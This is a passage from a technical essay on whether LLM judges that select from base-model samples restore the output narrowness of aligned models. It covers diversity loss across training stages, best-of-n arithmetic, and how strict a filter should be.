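Every checkpoint, including the base models, had difficulty judging whether a story fit its prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with intact stories written for a different prompt, and even under "better" the judges chose the right one only 50% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. This matters for base-model samples because they often wander off the subject. If the prompt asked for an account of the Grand Canyon, judges like these might reject a garbled one but pass a well-written column about air fares.

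One remedy is to ask the judge about relevance in a separate question before asking about quality. The higher agreement on instruction-following in the 30-pair comparison gives some reason to expect this to work, though nobody has tested it on off-topic base-model samples. A larger judge would probably also do better.

### Where a finished judge gets its preferences

Studies by Wataoka and colleagues and by Tutone and colleagues found that finished judges tend to score predictable text higher. Nik Khah and Bahreini's result doesn't contradict this, because alignment may not have caused that preference. It may come from pretraining, as OLMo-2's small preference seems to, or reflect real differences in quality that the first two studies didn't control for. Tutone and colleagues' judge also had ten times as many parameters, and they didn't compare it with its base model.

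Reward models offer better evidence that preferences from pretraining can survive later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used prompts asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, with 53 variations on the original wording. The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma models favored words about relationships. In an earlier case they cite, one developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data, yet the Gemma version gave its top score to "Love" and the Llama version to "Freedom". The base models' probabilities showed the same difference. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the difference persisted across changes in the source and amount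 of data. They studied values, not predictability, but their results mean that a judge's base model can affect what the judge selects.

Alignment can also add a preference that the base model lacked. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply at DPO. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages but didn't acquire the preference. The Instruct model's DPO data consisted of ranked chat responses, while the Think model's data contrasted strong and weak reasoning. So a model trained on different preference data might still change, even though no change was detected in two 7-billion-parameter families. Nik Khah and Bahreini had planned to include a third family, Tülu 3, but didn't run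 it, and nobody appears to have repeated their study or extended it to larger models.

They also never tested a judge on stories from its own model family, although pairing a base model with its own aligned version is the obvious way to build a pipeline. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the model family they were built on, even after accounting for differences in preference data. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that most prompted judges favoured text from related models more than people and unrelated judges did.

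Alignment training may not cause that lean. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a panel of three stronger models chose them. The excess was 25.6 percentage points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.2 for the Instruct version. The comparison isn't exact, because the base judge received two worked examples and the Instruct judge none, and some of the base model's excess may be poor judgement. Larger judges also had a smaller excess. A pipeline's designer can avoid the question by using a judge from a different model family, the only arrangement that Nik Khah and Bahreini's bound covers.

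## Whether selection brings the narrow output back

A judge brings back the aligned model's narrowness to the extent that it scores the answers that model gives most often above others of the same quality. Selection uses only the judge's scores, so it does not bring back narrowness that training produced in other ways. How much narrowness returns therefore depends on what caused the collapse and on how large the judge's preference for those answers is compared with the ordinary spread of its scores. The evidence points to a partial return, though a judge with a small but very consistent preference could remove almost all the variety in the pool.

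### Causes a judge can pass on

Suppose an aligned model nearly always compares time to a river. If this habit came from a reward model that scored rivers above equally good metaphors, that reward model will also favour rivers when it is used to select from base-model samples. If the habit came from supervised fine-tuning examples full of river metaphors, the reward model may not favour them.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety each stage of training removed from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. Its developers trained the same base model in three ways. The Think line began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct line started from that fine-tuned model and fine-tuned it further on examples from a wider set of sources. Both lines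 then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
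|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the entire net loss. In the Instruct line, 28 of the 66 points were lost in the later stages, which used preferences or rewards. DPO caused most of that later loss, and its data included preference pairs judged by GPT models, so this is the part of the loss that an aligned judge is most likely to bring back. This split between stages is only a rough guide, because how much a stage removes depends on what earlier stages left. For example, DPO removed little from Think because supervised fine-tuning had left little to remove.

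RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show how much a reward for good stories would narrow a model, because its rewards covered areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions, with none aimed at creative writing. On story prompts, RL-Zero models kept about all of the base model's diversity, but they won only about half of their comparisons with it, so their stories were no better overall. The final Think and Instruct models won over 97% of their comparisons and lost 63% of the diversity.

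Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can leave a model either less or more varied than its target data, depending on the model and dataset. When it does narrow the output, preferences may still contribute indirectly. The teacher models that wrote Olmo's examples had already been trained, and an aligned judge could share whatever preferences made their answers alike. Nobody has traced how much of the lost variety came from those preferences.

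Some of the loss of variety comes from the training process itself. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, varied the penalty that keeps a model near its reference during reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty reduced variety and generally made the model's summaries worse. In theory it should have preserved more variety, because the reference was the supervised model, which gave more varied answers than the model trained with reinforcement learning. The reward can't easily explain the result, since a stronger penalty gives the reward less influence. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another group that blamed the penalty for the loss of diversity, although developers had adopted it partly to prevent that loss.

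*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied on questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too. A judge ranking candidates for one request doesn't cause this kind of spread, because choosing an answer about holidays doesn't change the candidates generated for a later request about cars.

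The same reward model can have different effects in training and in selection, so results about training can't be assumed to hold for selection. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be a worse guide for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. The proof covers only the quality of outputs and doesn't address their variety.

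### Base samples filtered for correctness

Some of the variety the aligned model loses is unwanted. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and compared diversity among all outputs with diversity among the correct ones. If the loss remains when only correct outputs are counted, the model has narrowed its good answers, but if it disappears, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes.

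| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The correct base-model outputs are what a threshold filter with a perfect judge would keep, so the comparison is the closest available substitute for the missing experiment, with an answer checker in place of an aligned judge. On IFEval, filtering the base model's samples preserved most of the variety that the aligned models had lost. On HumanEval, it preserved hardly any, so even an unbiased judge would return programs about as similar to each other as the aligned model's. Code can still differ in ways that a general measure of meaning misses, and a separate comparison of program structure found Think's correct solutions fairly uniform.

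The gain can also be small in absolute terms. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these amounted to 1.7 distinct answers by a measure that counts near-duplicates as one. The final aligned models had about 15 correct answers, which amounted to 1.3 to 1.6. The 1.7 may be an underestimate, since it comes from fewer correct answers and the base model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6, below the recommended 1.0. Still, correct solutions to a school problem can't vary much. Holiday suggestions can vary much more, but no program can check which of them are acceptable.

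When answers can be counted, a pipeline can select without a judge by returning the most frequent one. This majority vote raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. Two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra allow a fairer comparison. An RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, gained 15% from voting, while Think with its reasoning switched off gained 7%. Voting would be a poor way to select metaphors because it returns the most common one.

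### Two equally common answers and a slight lean

A simple example can show how much a judge's preference for one answer matters. Suppose a request has two good answers, the Grand Canyon and Acadia, and the base model gives each half the time. The judge's scores for each answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its average score for the Grand Canyon is 0.3 higher. The figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions and are not experimental results.

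Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The Grand Canyon's share under best-of-n is

∫ (n/2) × φ(x − 0.3) × [ Φ(x)/2 + Φ(x − 0.3)/2 ]^(n−1) dx

where x is the winning score. The bracket is the chance that a random candidate scores below x, and all n − 1 rivals have to do so. For a threshold filter, the share is the Grand Canyon's pass rate divided by the sum of the two pass rates.

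| Selection | Grand Canyon's share |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| Best-of-2 | 54% |
| Best-of-10 | 61% |
| Best-of-100 | 68% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 73% |
| Threshold at Acadia's average score | 55% |
| Threshold two points above Acadia's average | 66% |

The Grand Canyon's share rises slowly with pool size because a larger pool affects it only by raising the winning score. The odds in favour of the Grand Canyon are exp(0.3x − 0.045) when the winning score is x. The winning score averages about 1.7 in a pool of ten and 3.4 in a pool of a thousand, which gives odds of 1.6 to 1 and 2.7 to 1. A 90% share would require a winning score of about 7.5, which would take trillions of samples. A preference of this size can't by itself produce the kind of collapse seen in aligned models.

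Selection can add to an imbalance already in the pool. If the base model gives the Grand Canyon 75% of the time, best-of-10 raises that to 83% and best-of-100 to 87%. Most of this narrowness comes from the base model, but a user who saw only the final answers might wrongly attribute it to the judge.

As in the earlier three-answer example, the same gap decides far more contests when candidates within a mode barely differ in score:

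| Standard deviation within each mode | Best-of-2 | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 83% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, best-of-10 returns Acadia about once in 230 requests, even though half the answers in the pool recommend it. Studies of judge bias usually report only a judge's average bias, not how much its scores vary among versions of the same answer.

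Nik Khah and Bahreini's upper bound on how much alignment increased a judge's preference for predictable text can be put into the same terms. The bound was about 5 percentage points for a pair of stories with an unusually large difference in predictability, so a judge with no preference before alignment would choose the more predictable story at most 55% of the time. Suppose a random candidate from the predictable mode also has a 55% chance of outscoring a random one from the other mode. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the gap d satisfies Φ(d/√2) = 0.55, and d is about 0.18. The predictable mode's share is then 57% under best-of-10, 61% under best-of-100 and 64% under best-of-1,000.

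This conversion assumes that the modes are equally common and have normally distributed scores. It also applies a result about small judges reading stories from another model family to a different task. The modes in a base-model pool might differ in predictability by more than those stories did. For OLMo-2's final judge, the bound is 6.4 points when one story's tokens are on average e (about 2.7) times less probable than the other's, which would bring the best-of-100 share to 64%.

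Treating 55% as the result of overlapping scores is the most doubtful step, because the judge might instead give almost every such pair the same 55–45 split, a gap of 0.2 in log-odds. If the scores of candidates within a mode have a standard deviation of only 0.1 on that scale, the gap is twice the standard deviation, and best-of-10 returns the predictable mode 97% of the time. The published bound is compatible with either case, so it doesn't establish that an aligned judge is safe to use with best-of-n.

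### The nearest published measurement

Kirk and colleagues are among the few to have measured the variety of best-of-n outputs. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, and trained a reward model on people's preferences between summaries. They used the reward model to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning and, separately, to pick the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model. Both methods used the same reward model, so any difference between their outputs should come from how they used it.

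In GPT-4's comparisons of quality, best-of-16 did better than reinforcement learning, which did better than the supervised model alone. In a separate test on following instructions, reinforcement learning did better than best-of-16. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity in two ways. Per-input diversity compares 16 outputs for the same post, averaged over 500 posts. Across-input diversity compares one output from each of the 500 posts, which shows whether a model writes in the same manner whatever the post.

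Reinforcement learning greatly reduced per-input diversity in wording and meaning, and slightly reduced across-input diversity. Best-of-16 had across-input diversity similar to the supervised model's or higher. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop in diversity under reinforcement learning. This supports the view that selection avoids some of the narrowing that training causes.

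This evidence doesn't settle whether selection narrows the output when the samples come from a base model. The samples here came from a supervised model, which might already have lost much of its variety. More importantly, the published per-input comparison covers only the supervised and reinforcement-learned models, not best-of-16 selection. A pipeline could have high across-input diversity even if it recommended the Grand Canyon to every traveller and the same car to every driver, because holidays and cars are different subjects. Measuring per-input diversity for best-of-16 would have required many more samples. Sixteen outputs per post take 256 samples, or 128,000 for 500 posts.

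Work on image generation compares base-model selection with training more directly. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of publicly released image models trained by reinforcement learning as a number of base-model samples. It also cites a concurrent study by Wang and Ying, in which the advantage of reinforcement learning over best-of-n sampling from the base model shrank or reversed when n was large. These results measure the quality of the selected images, so an image pipeline could score well while returning the same composition every time. For text, there seems to be no later test that compares judge-selected base samples with the aligned model's own modes.

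### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment needs a large pool of base-model samples for each open-ended prompt, say 1,000 samples. Every selection rule should choose from the same pool, so that a lucky set of samples can't favour one rule. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares reward models in a similar way. It generates candidates once for each of 1,000 prompts, reuses them for every method, and includes a random choice among them as a baseline.

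People, or a classifier checked against people, would sort the candidates into modes and mark which are acceptable. The judge would score every candidate once, and that is enough to calculate best-of-n for any n up to the size of the pool. If a candidate ranks i-th from the bottom among N with no ties, its chance of winning a random subset of n is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these chances over the candidates in a mode gives that mode's share after selection.

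The researchers would also sample the aligned model on the same prompts and compare its mode shares with those of the selected samples. A simple measure of the distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of their absolute differences. The next table uses invented shares for the holiday request.

| Source of the answer | Grand Canyon | Acadia | Elsewhere | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
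| Aligned model | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0 |
| Random base sample | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50 |
| Random acceptable base sample | 48% | 30% | 22% | 42 |
| Judge's choice from the base pool | 55% | 28% | 17% | 35 |

The judge moved the output 15 points towards the aligned model. The third row shows that eight of those points would have come from removing unacceptable answers and choosing at random from the rest, because the "elsewhere" suggestions included more unacceptable ones. The other seven reflect the judge's choices among acceptable answers, so not all of the movement is evidence of bias.

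Those seven points might still be justified if the acceptable Grand Canyon answers were better written. To compare modes at equal quality, the researchers would therefore need people to rate the quality of the acceptable candidates without knowing the judge's scores. They should report how concentrated the shares are as well as the distance, because a judge with unusual preferences could narrow the output to Acadia without making it resemble the aligned model's.

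The number of selections a test needs depends on how strong the lean is. For prompts like the evenly split example, by a standard calculation, a test needs about 150 independent selections to have an 80% chance of detecting the move from 50% to 61% under best-of-10. Detecting the move to 54% under best-of-2 would take over 1,000. A test with a small n and a few dozen prompts could easily miss a real shift, so a null result would be weak evidence that there was none.

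### Results that could mislead

The judge that selects the answers shouldn't also grade them. If its scores were pure noise, the winner among ten candidates would still score about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Rescoring the winners with the same reward model would show the same improvement, even though they were no better than randomly chosen answers. Liu and colleagues warn that best-of-n amplifies a reward model's errors in this way. In the study of active preference learning, two other reward models grade the selections. That is better, but models trained on similar preferences may share a bias towards the usual answer, so human ratings are still necessary.

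Watermarking is an extreme example of why variety has to be measured separately for each prompt. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in generated text so that software can recognise it later. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) aimed to repair the damage watermarks do to aligned models by sampling a few watermarked answers and having a reward model choose one. One of their two schemes, the Gumbel watermark, replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding text. Averaged over keys, each answer keeps its original probability. With a fixed key, however, the model gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, so a pool of four samples contains four copies of one answer. Answers to different prompts still differ, so variety measured across prompts could still be high. Verma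 and colleagues had to add randomness to the scheme before selection could work.

Counting different words can also mislead. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Researchers who used only the first measure would conclude that alignment had more than tripled the variety.

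Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a measure of variety that needs neither word counts nor embeddings. They give a base model several answers to one prompt and record how surprising the last one is after the others. If the answers repeat an idea, the earlier ones make the last easier to predict. Their score multiplies this surprise by a term for how plausible each answer is alone, so that random characters don't count as variety. The score fell at every stage of OLMo-2's training, from the base model to the final one.

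The plausibility term is a drawback in selection experiments because a judge that favours predictable text will raise it, which could hide a loss of modes. The score also depends on the model that computes it. Khoriaty and colleagues built one set of coherent answers in three modes and another set with scrambled text. GPT-2 scored the coherent set higher (0.26 against 0.19), but the much stronger Qwen2.5-3B scored the scrambled set higher (0.29 against 0.19). When the single score is ambiguous, Khoriaty and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of surprise as answers accumulate.

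### What counts as similar

Schaeffer and colleagues' main complaint about *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, is that its similarity scores lack a sensible baseline. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per query from each model and compared their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one query was above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different questions. One answer might describe an invented religion and the other the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

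Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original answers from 43 of the models and identified different ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label each answer from its text.

| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
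| Answers to different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Different ideas, found by clustering | 0.72 | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a model | 0.70 | 20% |

The comparable figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is 61.2% of same-prompt pairs above 0.8 similarity, measured with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas. Some convergence therefore remains under the stricter baseline, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in at least one version of their paper, where a caption describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

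The stricter baseline is also limited, because models wrote all the answers. If models share a style when they write about the same topic, that style makes even different ideas look more similar. Answers written by people would reveal this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline. Nobody knows, then, whether people would compare time to a river less often than the models do.

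In a selection experiment, an answer recommending the Grand Canyon and one recommending Acadia might have a similarity score of 0.7 just because both suggest a summer trip. If selection raised the average similarity from 0.70 to 0.75, it could have removed a destination or only off-topic answers. The share of answers recommending each destination distinguishes these cases more directly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute what *Artificial Hivemind* infers from the convergence. The version they quote concludes that preserving diversity requires changes to training, because the sampling method min-p left most of the similarity in place. They reply that one method's failure is little evidence about others, and that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity from it. If they are right, the min-p result is not evidence against selection, which is also applied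 after training.

Rewording the prompt to ask 15 aligned models to write as a poet known for startling imagery increased one embedding measure of each model's diversity by 66%. Among the answers that could be classified, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of all answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled from 20%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Even so, rewording a prompt takes almost no compute compared with generating a pool of 1,000 samples, so a fair test should compare selection with an aligned model given such a prompt.

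## How strict the filter should be

A stricter filter usually leaves better answers, but fewer of them. It may also leave fewer kinds of answer, depending on how many samples the base model generates and which ones the judge rejects.

### Expected coverage

Suppose a mode makes up a share p of the pool, and the judge passes a fraction a of that mode's texts. One sample gives a surviving text in that mode with probability p × a, so N independent samples all fail to give one with probability (1 − p × a)^N. Expected coverage adds up the chance of at least one survivor over all acceptable modes:

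Σ [ 1 − (1 − p × a)^N ]

As an invented example, take ten acceptable modes with shares of 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1%, and a judge that passes the same fraction of each. The formula gives these numbers of modes covered:

| Acceptance rate | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.4 |

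With 100 samples, cutting the acceptance rate from 50% to 5% loses more than five modes. Drawing 1,000 samples at the 5% rate recovers nearly all of them, because coverage here depends almost entirely on the number of accepted samples, which is again 50 on average.

Rare modes take the most samples to keep. If the filter accepts 5% of samples, a batch of 100 has a 78% chance of including at least one accepted sample from the largest mode, but only a 5% chance of including one from the smallest. Raising the chance for the smallest mode to 95% takes about 6,000 samples.

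### What more samples can't restore

If the judge passes all modes equally often, a stricter filter only increases the number of samples needed, because the modes' relative shares don't change. If the judge rejects every sample from one mode, that mode's term in the sum is zero for any N, so coverage in the example can't exceed nine. A mode that passes a tenth as often as the others needs ten times as many samples for the same chance of surviving.

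Raising the cut-off can turn a rare mode into a missing one. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores and never gives a lake town more than 7. A cut-off of 7 makes lake towns rare, and a cut-off of 8 removes them. With finer scores the change is gradual, but it still affects some modes more than others. Suppose scores within each mode are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and one mode's average is one standard deviation below the others'. A cut-off that passes 50% of the other modes' texts passes 16% of that mode's, while one that passes 5% of the others' passes only 0.4%. The stricter cut-off takes ten times as many samples to yield the same number of texts from the other modes, and about 39 times as many for the lower-scoring mode.

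Strict rules applied while the model is writing lose variety in a way that extra samples can't repair. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for rules that drop tokens below some point in the model's ranking. They assume that at m positions in the text, a cut-off precise enough to exclude bad tokens must also discard a constant fraction of the good ones. If at least 1 − δ of the finished outputs have to be valid, the share of all valid outputs that the model can still reach is at most

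(1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−cm)

where c and C are positive constants. The share shrinks exponentially with m because the losses multiply. For example, a rule that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 50 positions leaves about 0.5% of valid answers reachable. A judge that reads whole answers makes one decision about each, so its losses don't compound in this way.

### Counting variety only among good answers

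Most measures of diversity count bad answers along with good ones. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Diversity in meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after reinforcement learning with PPO. These scores don't show whether the summaries lost after DPO and PPO were good.

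Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts only the variety among outputs that meet a quality bar. They tested it first on programs, because software can check their validity and meaning. They adapted 108 programming contest problems by removing the goal and leaving the input format, an example input and the name of the function to write, so the programs could compute anything. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem.

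A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they give the same output on every test input. The score is the number of different meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32. If 12 of the 32 programs are valid and they have nine different meanings, the score is 9/32, or 28%.

Shypula and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at two sizes each, using three prompt formats. The aligned versions came from Meta and from the Tülu recipes. On programs, the aligned models had higher effective diversity than the base models, with an effect size of 1.34. Effect size here is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The base models scored higher on an embedding-based measure of diversity that ignores quality, with an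 effect size of 1.53.

In Shypula and colleagues' study, aligned models scored higher on overall diversity mainly because many more of their programs ran. Among valid programs alone, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than supervised ones, but their extra valid programs more than made up for this in the overall score. The valid-only comparison didn't include base models, so it doesn't show how varied a base model's programs would be after filtering.

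For stories, they used 100 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each story's quality and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's score is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

The published averages for prompts without examples, multiplied by 100, are less favourable to alignment than the program results:

| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
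|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B, supervised | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

At 8 billion parameters, Tülu's final model scored almost twice as high as the base model, but Meta's Instruct version scored lower than the base. At 70 billion, the base model beat both final aligned models. With two worked examples in the prompt, however, Tülu's final model beat the base model 18.6 to 10.1. The supervised versions scored highest at both sizes in the table.

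Some of the story results are also inconsistent. In the paper's significance tests, reinforcement learning has a large advantage over supervised fine-tuning, but its raw average is better in only four of the nine matching pairs of Tülu 3 models and prompts. The general advantage of aligned models over base models is better supported, because it appeared again in a separate test with ten prompts each for stories, arguments and brainstorming. However, an aligned model judged quality in all these writing tests, so any bias towards aligned prose would raise the aligned models' scores. The program results don't have that problem, but their quality bar is low, because a program can run without doing anything useful.

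### When a base model still covers more

These results are the most serious objection to sampling from a base model. If an aligned model gives more answers per sample that are both good and different from each other, a designer could fill the pool from the aligned model and wouldn't need the base model.

The best reply is that effective diversity counts bad outputs against the model, while a pipeline discards them. With 32 samples at a 5% acceptance rate, the base model in the ten-mode example covers 1.4 modes, for a score of 4.4%. With 1,000 samples it covers 8.6, but the score falls to 0.9% because it divides by the number of samples. Shypula and colleagues themselves show that this score tends to zero as samples increase for any model with a finite number of meanings, so it can compare models only at equal sample sizes and can't measure how many modes a pipeline could cover by drawing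 more samples.

Extra samples help an aligned model too. For any one mode, the better source is the model with the higher p × a, the mode's share of outputs times the acceptance rate. The base model is therefore better only if alignment reduced the mode's share by a larger factor than it raised the acceptance rate. If 5% of the base model's outputs pass the filter and 90% of the aligned model's do, alignment has raised the acceptance rate 18-fold, so the base model is better only for modes that alignment has made more than 18 times rarer.

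The next table applies this to the ten modes, using two hypothetical aligned models. In the first, each of the nine less common modes appears a seventh as often as in the base model. In the second, each appears a hundredth as often. The most common mode makes up the rest of the output in both.

| Samples | Base model, 5% accepted | Aligned, nine modes a seventh as common | Aligned, nine modes a hundredth as common |
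|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 5.0 |

The first aligned model gives its most common answer 90% of the time and would look badly collapsed in a sample of ten, yet it's a better source than the base model at every pool size. The second gives its most common answer 99.3% of the time and is a worse source than the base model. It's hard to tell the two aligned models apart from a small sample, because they differ mostly in how often they give rare answers. Nobody seems to have measured, mode by mode, how much rarer alignment makes the answers that a pipeline would need to recover.

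Acceptance rates vary widely by task. On the school mathematics problems that Karouzos and colleagues used, the aligned models were right less than twice as often as the base model. So if alignment had made one kind of answer half as common among the correct ones, the base model would still produce correct answers of that kind more often. A stricter cut-off usually puts the base model at a disadvantage, since fewer of its outputs score highly.

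Results on formal proofs confirm that the ranking of models can change with the number of attempts. In Kruszewski and colleagues' tests, no model was best at every number of attempts. The supervised model they started from solved a fairly broad range of problems within 256 attempts but had a low success rate on a single attempt. One of the models they trained from it beat it at 256 attempts as well, so training doesn't have to reduce coverage.

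The comparison should also account for the compute needed to generate each sample. Shypula and colleagues found that smaller models produced more unique valid programs per parameter, and models of around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient. Generating a thousand samples from a small base model might therefore take less compute than generating a hundred from a large aligned one, although the judge would still have to read them all. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 samples per problem and warn that some models may run out of new programs sooner than others.

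### A critic for commonsense statements

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) shows what is lost in practice when a filter is strict. The project used GPT-3, which was then a base model, to write statements about everyday cause and effect, such as that a person who learns to type fast first needed to take typing lessons. GPT-3 was given numbered examples to continue, which produced 165,000 events. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten completions for each event under each of seven relations, such as what the person needed beforehand or how they feel afterwards. Removing duplicates and very short outputs left about 6.5 million statements.

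The judge, which they called a critic, was a small classifier, not an aligned language model. They trained it on part of a set of 10,000 statements that people had marked as acceptable or not. It learned to reject badly worded events and bad logic, such as the inference that a man who can't find his shirt is wearing one. They then tried several cut-offs and had people rate the statements that passed.

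To measure variety, they removed statements that shared too much wording with others about the same event and relation, and counted the rest. The last column below shows how many acceptable statements are lost for each unacceptable one removed, compared with the row above. It is calculated from the rounded published figures.

| Statements kept | Acceptable to people | Distinct statements | Distinct share | Good lost per bad removed |
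|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no critic) | 78.5% | 4.38 million | 68% | |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 3.68 million | 72% | 0.7 |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 3.25 million | 74% | 2 |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.33 million | 78% | 5 |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.00 million | 80% | 9 |

The first cut is worthwhile because it removes more bad statements than good ones and raises the corpus's acceptance rate above the 86.8% of a comparable human-written collection. The last cut removes about nine good statements for each bad one, because few bad statements are left for the critic to reject.

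West and colleagues were surprised that the distinct share rose as the filter became stricter. They suggest that GPT-3 may use stock sentence patterns for statements that make no sense, in which case removing those statements would improve both quality and variety. But deleting statements at random can also raise the share. Suppose six statements about an event include two pairs of near-duplicates, so four of the six (67%) are distinct. Two statements kept at random will be distinct from each other 13 times out of 15, which gives an average distinct share of 93%. West and colleagues compared the filtered collections with the full one, but a random subset of the same size would have been a better baseline.

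For anyone who wants a wide range of statements, the number of distinct statements matters more than their share, and that number fell by more than half. A strict critic could also reject every completion for an event. West and colleagues left the combination of GPT-3 and critic out of one comparison because it couldn't guarantee an answer to every question.

The strictest filter still worked best for their own purpose, training a smaller model to produce such statements. People accepted 78.4% of that model's outputs when it learned from the unfiltered collection, 82.9% with the collection of 4.4 million and 87.5% with the collection of 2.5 million. In the same test, they accepted only 73.3% of GPT-3's own outputs.

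Later work with the same statements did not find that stricter filters were better. *CAR* (2023) used the statements to train two models to answer commonsense questions, with no filter and with critic cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. One model did best with a cut-off of 0.7 and the other with no filter. Neither model gained much, and the generated statements alone were less useful than human-written ones.

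### Setting a cut-off

A cut-off can't come from the judge's scale alone, because a score of 7 may mean different things for different judges and prompts. A designer can set one by testing the judge on a labelled sample:

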